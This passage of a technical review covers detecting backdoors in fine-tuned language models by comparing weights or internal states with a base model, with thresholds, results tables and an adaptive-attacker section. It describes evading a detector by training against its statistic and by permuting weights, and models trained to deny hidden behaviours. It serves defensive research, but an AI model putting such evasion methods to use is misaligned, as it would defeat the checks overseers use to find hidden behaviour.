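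Because backdoors are rare, a researcher could estimate a detector's false alarm rate without knowing which models are clean. If ten of the 447,457 fine-tunes have backdoors, a random sample of 2,995 has only about a 6% chance of containing even one. The researcher could run the detector on such a sample, count every flag as a false alarm and get nearly the right rate. Limiting the number of models per author would make the sampled models more independent of one another, but it would under-represent prolific uploaders.

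### Thresholds from ranks

A defender can also set the threshold by comparing a suspect's rank with those of clean reference models. The *conformal p-value* is

p = (1 + number of reference models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of reference models. If 3 of 99 reference models score at least as high as the suspect, p is 0.04. A benign suspect from the same population is equally likely to land at any position in the ranking. Flagging models with p ≤ 0.01 therefore gives an average false-alarm rate of at most 1%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The reference models must not be ones that the detector learned from, because it may give those unusually low scores.

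With n reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With Lelle's four clean adapters, it is 0.2, so no suspect could count as abnormal at the 1% level. That level requires at least 99 reference models, and a 0.01% level requires at least 9,999.

A defender with fewer reference models can use z-scores and assume a normal curve, but this is risky when the models come from mixed recipes. Suppose 95% of benign scores follow one normal curve, and the other 5%, from unusual recipes, follow a normal curve with the same average and three times the spread. A z-score threshold of 3.72 would give a false-alarm rate of 0.01% if all the scores followed a single normal curve, but it gives 0.36% for this mixture, or about 1,600 false alarms on the hub instead of 45.

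The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets, while a defender usually has just one, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out. With 99 reference models and the threshold at the highest score, the average false-alarm rate is 1%. But 37% of defenders would have a true rate above 1%, and 5% would have one above 3%, because their reference sets happened to contain no high-scoring models.

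Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of defenders, such as 95%. If the threshold is the highest reference score, a defender needs 299 reference models to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. This matches the number in the earlier table because the calculation is the same.

They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for running many tests at once, works with ordinary conformal p-values. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flags below a chosen level, again on average over reference sets. Flagging 20 of 447,457 models this way, while allowing half of the flags to be wrong, requires p-values of about 0.00002 or less, and therefore roughly 45,000 clean reference models.

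All of this assumes that the reference models and the benign suspects are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A reference set from a single recipe isn't exchangeable with community uploads. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, mentions extensions for populations that differ in known ways. For example, if rank-64 adapters are twice as common on the hub as in the reference set, the defender can give the rank-64 references twice the weight. But no weighting can make up for a recipe missing from the reference set.

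### Separate thresholds and their cost

A single threshold can have an acceptable overall false-alarm rate and still be unfair to some developers. If 5% of benign adapters use an uncommon training method, and the detector flags a fifth of those and no others, the overall rate is 1%, but the rate for developers who use that method is 20%.

To prevent this, the defender can set a separate threshold for each combination of base model, rank and method. They can often read or infer these from the files. Scores also vary less within such a group, so backdoored models should stand out more.

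This approach requires many reference models. Twenty base models, four ranks and two methods make 160 groups. Certifying a 1% false-alarm rate in each group takes 299 clean models per group, or 47,840 in total. Certifying 0.1% takes 479,200, more than all the fine-tunes in the census.

Published detectors need different numbers of reference models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 labelled adapters, and they list needing a new labelled set for each model family as a limitation. Lelle warns that a single weight statistic may not give a usable threshold even after recalibration for a new base model. Khilar finds that five clean fine-tunes of the base model are enough, even if their tasks differ from the suspect model's, but uses them to find the most unusual token within one model. Five references can't support a false-alarm rate below about 17% for deciding whether to flag a model,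 because the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/6.

Some groups will have too few reference models to set a useful threshold. The detector can then return no verdict or use a broader group, with less reliable error rates. An attacker could exploit either policy by choosing an unusual rank or method. Grouping also can't remove variation caused by undisclosed learning rates and training lengths.

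### Attackers who adapt to the detector

The calculations so far assume a fixed distribution of backdoored scores, but an attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to change it. Pichler and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically. In their setup, a coin flip determines whether a model is trained on clean data or on data where an attacker has replaced a share of the examples. The detector is then used to determine which kind of data the model was trained on, given the trained weights and some additional clean data.

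They begin with a detector that has much more information. It sees the training data itself and knows both the clean distribution and the attacker's. Even so, its error rate is at least

½ − ½ TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ),

where P₀ᴺ and P₁ᴺ are the distributions of clean and poisoned training sets with N examples. This is another form of the overlap limit. When half the models have backdoors, the error rate is the average of the false-alarm rate and the share of backdoors missed, which can't be lower than (1 − TV)/2.

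In the next result, the detector doesn't know the attack, but it still sees the training data and knows the clean distribution. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, every such detector does no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and backdoor. A detector that sees only the weights has less information, so the result applies to it too.

When the number of possible examples is finite, detection isn't ruled out, but it can require impossibly large training sets. An error rate of 10% on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, would require at least about 10⁹⁴² examples. By the same formula, the minimum for texts of 1,000 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary would be about 10²³⁴⁸.

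Under the theorem, a detector must work for every possible clean distribution and every backdoor distribution that differs from it by at least a set amount, including one designed to defeat that detector. A defender who can rule out some kinds of data or attack faces an easier problem, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors have worked in specific settings. The theorem also proves only that a successful attack exists, not that an attacker could easily find it.

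Khilar shows that evading a detector can be easy in practice. He added his own detection statistic to the training objective as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping its score low. He trained eight models this way, two at each of four penalty strengths, and the detector failed to identify the trigger in any of them. The backdoor worked in all eight, and accuracy on ordinary prompts was unchanged. However, in every model the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places in the weights that the detector examined. The penalty defeated the rule for combining the results from those places, but it did not remove the evidence from the delta.

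## What a comparison can still show when the benign delta is large

Comparing a model with its base can still help find a small hidden change when benign training has changed the model heavily, though detectors that measure only the size of the delta often miss it. A hidden direction can be visible among the singular values even if it makes up a small fraction of the delta, and methods that run the model on text can find changes that norms and ranks miss.

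### One hidden direction in noise

Suppose the benign changes to a 4096 × 4096 matrix are independent noise with standard deviation s. The largest singular value of the noise is about 2√n · s, or 128s. Now add a hidden direction with strength θ. If θ is greater than √n · s, or 64s, the largest singular value of the sum is about

θ + ns²/θ,

which is always above 128s. If θ is smaller, the largest singular value stays near 128s, and the strongest direction in the decomposition has almost nothing to do with the hidden one. The threshold is half the noise maximum because noise adds to the apparent strength of the hidden direction.

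The threshold is therefore 0.0064 for s = 0.0001 and 0.064 for s = 0.001. If the base weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the norms of these deltas are 0.5% and 5% of the base weight norm. A hidden direction of strength 0.05 would produce a singular value four times the noise maximum in the smaller delta, but would not stand out from the noise in the larger one because it is below the threshold.

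The table gives more examples for s = 0.001. The last column is the cosine similarity between the true hidden direction and the strongest direction the decomposition finds. Above the threshold, this similarity is √(1 − (64s/θ)²).

| Strength of hidden direction | Largest singular value | Similarity to the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.128 | about 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.131 | 0.60 |
| 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.87 |
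| 0.256 | 0.272 | 0.97 |

The threshold rises in proportion to the delta's norm, which is 4096s, but a direction at the threshold has only 1/64 of that norm and 1/4096 of the squared norm. After heavy continued pretraining, s can reach 0.02, which puts the threshold at 1.28. To reach it, a hidden direction would have to be half as strong as the strongest direction in a noise-like base matrix.

### Strong benign directions

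Real benign deltas are harder to search than noise because they contain strong directions. If the strongest benign direction held 4.2% of the squared norm, as it did on average in Altaf's full fine-tune, its singular value in the example with s = 0.001 would be about 0.84, or 13 times the threshold. A backdoor direction of strength 0.1 would also exceed the threshold but could rank below many benign directions. The defender then couldn't use singular values to work out which of the strong directions was suspicious.

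The singular vectors may also blend a benign direction with a backdoor direction if the two have nearly equal strengths. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests might share an output direction with ordinary helpfulness training. It would then strengthen an existing benign direction instead of adding a new one.

Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. One direction in the fifth layer's attention output matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, but it was only the twelfth strongest direction in that matrix.

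### Watching directions while the model runs

Their method, WeightWatch, finds such directions without access to the trigger. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and takes the 20 strongest output directions of the difference for two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP down matrix. As the model processes text, WeightWatch computes the cosine similarity between each token's internal state and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values seen in normal use and flags any prompt that produces a value outside that range.

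For the backdoor tests, Zhong and Raghunathan used a mix of 50,000 real and synthetic conversations and set aside a tenth to measure false positives. The table shows the results on models trained to obey harmful requests when given a trigger. The PPO models were trained on poisoned human feedback using PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Training method | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
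|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four different types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One phrase | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two phrases together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two phrases | 93% | 0.60% |
| PPO | One phrase | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the range as 93–100%, which leaves out the 67% result. They attribute that result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the calibration conversations, which would widen the normal range. But when they retrained the model with rarer trigger words, the share of completions flagged rose only to 70%. The retrained model was somewhat incoherent, so the retraining doesn't settle the cause.

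An earlier version of the work reported weaker results on full fine-tunes, flagging 56–99% of triggered completions. Those models had small, inconsistent training data and often produced incoherent text. After Zhong and Raghunathan regenerated the data and retrained the models, the rates rose to 93–100%, so the earlier gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning probably came from the data.

However, these full fine-tunes are a weak test of large benign deltas. They ran for at most 500 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00001, which implies a relative delta norm of roughly 1% under the random-walk estimate. Half of their training examples also contained a trigger. An attacker who hides a few hundred poisoned examples among a million ordinary ones would leave a weaker trace of the backdoor in the weights.

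The PPO models are a better test, because their deltas contain both safety training and a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with a simpler method on these models. The simpler method measures only how much a prompt's internal state differs between the fine-tune and the base. When set to flag 2% of normal prompts, it caught 96–97% of triggered prompts on two models but only 12%, 20% and 52% on the other three. On those three, it flagged harmful prompts more often without the trigger than with it, because safety training had changed the model's response to them more than the backdoor had changed its response to triggered prompts. WeightWatch caught 98.7–100% of triggered prompts on all five models by checking each direction separately.

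The false-positive rates in the table are for prompts, not models. If WeightWatch wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts on a clean model, there is a 99% chance that it will flag at least one of 1,000. A rule that treated any model with a flagged prompt as suspect would therefore flag nearly every clean model in regular use. Measuring a false-alarm rate for models would require running WeightWatch on many clean fine-tunes and choosing how many flagged prompts make a model suspect.

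Zhong and Raghunathan also derive an upper bound on the per-prompt false-positive rate. After n − 1 normal prompts, the next has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t ranges, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. WeightWatch skips the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, which gives 2,320 ranges for Llama-2-7B. With 45,000 calibration prompts, the bound is about 10%. The measured rates are much lower, probably because the same odd prompts set new maximums or minimums in many directions and because WeightWatch doesn't flag values that fall only slightly outside a range.

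### Themes in large instruction-tuning deltas

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied WeightWatch to the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each with its base model. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. They then sampled ten conversations from each end and had a language model summarise each group in at most ten words.

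Some of the themes matched the models' behaviour. Emoji appeared in 26 of Qwen's summaries, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Mathematics appeared in 5.3% of Llama's summaries and 1.5% of OLMo's.

OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the themes against it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data, yet three directions concerned them. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the data, but no summary mentioned it. So if a theme is missing from the strongest directions, that is poor evidence that it was missing from the training data.

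Some of the themes may also come from the conversations used to search for them. All three models had Midjourney directions and processed the same million conversations. Running those conversations through random directions would show how often such themes arise by chance. The summaries can also omit subjects. For one Llama direction, two of the ten sampled conversations were about Chinese politics, and others covered subjects such as programming and Japanese grammar. The ten-word summary mentioned none of these.

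This method shows that a large benign delta can contain readable information about training. But it can find a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the conversations, because a secret phrase that nobody types produces no extreme conversation to read.

### Comparing internal states

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found traces of training without using prompts related to it. They ran a fine-tune and its base on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' internal states at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words, and also added the averages to the fine-tune's internal state to see what it would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translated words included "Culinary".

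An AI agent that had this evidence and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad aim of training for 91% of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. An agent without the evidence did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues directly tested the effect of a larger benign delta in one experiment. Their narrow fine-tunes started from chat models, so they could subtract either the chat model or the original base model. Subtracting the base model adds all the chat training to the difference. The trace was weaker, but the agent identified the training aim about as well as when they subtracted the chat model, in tests of five false-fact datasets on two model families.

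Mixing in unrelated data had a much larger effect. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web texts to a training set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B they reduced it to the level of an unmodified model. When the set had equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade was too low to count as identifying even the broad topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, though for two of the three models the drop was fairly small.

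Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting to a theme that all the fine-tuning documents share. The model can predict those documents better by always favouring the theme, so it learns to favour it even on unrelated text. When they removed this constant shift, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of web text improved in two. Broad chat training has no single shared theme, and it left little or no trace. The breadth of the training data therefore seems to matter more than the size of the delta.

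This is a problem for backdoor detection, because an attacker can hide poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset. A well-made backdoor should also have little effect on text without the trigger, which is the only text this method uses.

Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, used a similar comparison to sort fine-tunes by field. They ran each model on five generic instructions and averaged the differences between its last internal state and the base model's. For each of three base models, they trained 15 adapters, three in each of five fields, each on a separate sample of data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 for wrong groups to 1 for perfect ones, to measure how well the adapters grouped by field.

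| What they compared | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Adapter weights, as one long list | −0.04 |
| Positions of the most important changed weights | 0.19 |
| Differences in internal state | 0.61 |

The raw adapter weights probably did badly because much of a delta is specific to one run and because different pairs of B and A can give the same product. These differences matter less for the internal states, which depend on the product's effect on the model.

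Xu and colleagues also trained adapters on two fields at once. The shift from a mixture was more like the sum of the two separate shifts than like either one alone. Training on both maths and code produced a shift with a similarity of 0.70 to the maths shift, 0.27 to the code shift and 0.73 to their sum. If code can be so much less visible than maths in an ordinary mixture, a few poisoned examples could be much harder to see.

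### Models that describe a delta

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model answer questions about how fine-tuning changed it. The method transferred to fine-tunes made with higher-rank adapters and, to some extent, to full fine-tunes.

*LoRAcles*, a 2026 workshop paper, instead trains a separate model to take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. This model was trained on up to 100,000 adapters and achieved the best results on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to deny their hidden behaviours. It was the first such tool with some success at describing triggers defined by meaning rather than exact words. It can describe some behaviours in full fine-tunes, but its answers are sometimes made up and it finds only the most prominent changes. The published training data includes adapters trained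 on 1–22 documents for up to three epochs, which is much narrower than instruction tuning.

Differences in training recipe also affect such tools. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) tests the added-adapter approach on models with unfamiliar ranks, learning rates and training lengths, and improves its accuracy by also training on averages of existing fine-tunes. Changing the rank alone lowered scores only slightly. When trained only on rank-1 adapters, the original method scored 3.95 out of 5 on new rank-1 adapters and 3.89 on rank-64 adapters, while the *WaXup* version scored 4.24 and 4.19. However, the descriptions of all the test tasks had appeared in training, so these scores measure how well the tool recognises a known task in a new fine-tune.

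A simpler method is to keep only the strongest direction of each matrix's delta and ask the resulting model about itself. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a LessWrong post, tests this on AuditBench. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the hidden behaviour in 85–98% of the models trained on documents describing it, but in only 18–38% of those trained on example conversations.

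Most matrices in the post's document-trained adapter had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so one direction held much of the change. The method did worse on a model trained to exploit 52 different biases, whose delta was spread over more directions. The investigator found none of the biases with one direction per matrix, and three of them with two or three directions. A broad benign fine-tune would probably be harder still, since even its strongest directions could involve many unrelated skills.

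### Unusual deltas and particular behaviours

A detector can test whether a delta is unusual or whether it contains a particular behaviour. Large benign changes affect these tests differently. To search for an unknown direction in noise, a defender needs it to be stronger than 64s. Testing for a known one is much easier. If u is its output direction and v its input direction, both of length 1, the defender can compute

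uᵀΔWv.

The hidden direction adds θ to this number, and noise adds a random amount with standard deviation s. A result above 6s would be convincing even after testing a million candidates, because noise alone would produce a result that high in only about one in a thousand such searches. With s = 0.001, the threshold falls from 0.064 to about 0.006.

The advantage depends on knowing the direction accurately. If the defender's u and v each have a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to the true ones, the hidden direction contributes 0.09θ. θ would then have to exceed 67s to be detected, which is no better than searching without knowing the direction. Benign training could also change the model along the same direction for a legitimate reason.

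*Steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes how to obtain a direction for a named behaviour by training two small fine-tunes, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and subtracting one delta from the other. Early evidence suggests that this direction can reveal a worrying trait as it develops in training, without inputs that make the model misbehave. A defender could use it to test for a common harm, such as obeying dangerous requests, but it would be less useful for a backdoor whose behaviour the defender hasn't anticipated.

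Even a direction that responds to a trigger may not show that the model has a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan saved their full fine-tunes every 100 steps and found that the backdoors became reliable at about step 250. But WeightWatch already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100 in all six models whose trigger was a single phrase or a required pair of phrases. It may have been detecting that the models recognised the trigger before they had fully learned the harmful response. Petrowitsch and colleagues' clean controls also recognised their trigger. To claim that a delta contains a backdoor, a defender needs to show that the trigger changes the model's answers.

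Conversely, a model's delta can change a great deal while its behaviour stays the same. In *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) could substantially change the individual values, distribution shape and even signs of the deltas of instruction-tuned, reasoning and vision models without losing performance. A delta can therefore have unusual statistics because someone edited or compressed a benign model. An attacker could try similar edits to make a backdoored delta look ordinary, although a test of normal performance wouldn't show whether the backdoor had survived.

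### Making the comparison smaller

The most direct way to reduce a large benign delta is to subtract a closer ancestor. For a delta like OLMo 2 1B's, subtracting the preference-trained model instead of the original base would lower the threshold in the 4096 × 4096 example from about 0.125 to 0.0064 or less. In most of their tests, Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the model that fine-tuning started from, often a chat model, rather than the original pretrained model. Subtracting a closer ancestor works only if the defender can obtain that ancestor and trusts it.

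A defender could also ask the uploader for checkpoints saved during training and compare each with the next. Suppose 10,000 random steps produce changes with s = 0.002, so the threshold is 0.128. Splitting the run into ten equal parts reduces s in each part by a factor of √10, and the threshold falls to 0.040. A backdoor learned entirely within one part could then be detected at about a third of the strength otherwise needed. But a backdoor learned evenly over the whole run would be harder to find, because each part would contain only a tenth of its strength. A dishonest uploader could also withhold checkpoints or supply false ones.

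With the training recipe and the data, a defender could repeat the training and learn what norm, rank and layer profile to expect. Subtracting the repeated run's delta might not leave a smaller one, because that run adds its own noise. With the recipe alone, the defender could still build a better benign reference set. If the uploader lied about the recipe, a mismatch could expose the lie, but it wouldn't show what the model had learned.

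An attacker can also spoil the subtraction by reordering a model's internal dimensions, which leaves its outputs unchanged. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that WeightWatch would then fail, but the norm of the difference would be suspiciously large. The defender would know that something was wrong with the comparison but not whether the model had a backdoor.

### Tests without a base model

Subtracting the base model can remove more interference than it leaves, even when the delta includes safety training. Some methods don't use a base model, and Zhong and Raghunathan tested this approach by applying WeightWatch directly to the weights of the five PPO models. It flagged every triggered completion on two of them, but only 7%, 43% and 45% on the other three. The false-positive rate was about 10% throughout, so the 7% result is no better than chance. When they subtracted the base first, WeightWatch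 flagged 99–100% on all five models, at much lower false-positive rates.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's behavior, without needing the base model or the trigger. The scanner prompts the model with special markers from its chat format, which can make a backdoored model repeat parts of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. It then picks out suspicious phrases and checks how each one affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't always need to find the exact phrase.

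Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including LoRA fine-tunes, and reports a low false-positive rate, though it gives no figure in the announcement. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and less well when the response varies, as with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. It can also miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

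The scanner doesn't use the weight delta in its calculation, but extensive training could still affect the result. If the model forgets the poisoned examples while the backdoor survives, the scanner has less text to search for the trigger. A benign model might also have memorised a phrase that makes its answers predictable, such as the opening of a standard legal notice. The defender can test such a phrase by adding it to ordinary prompts and checking whether the model does anything harmful.
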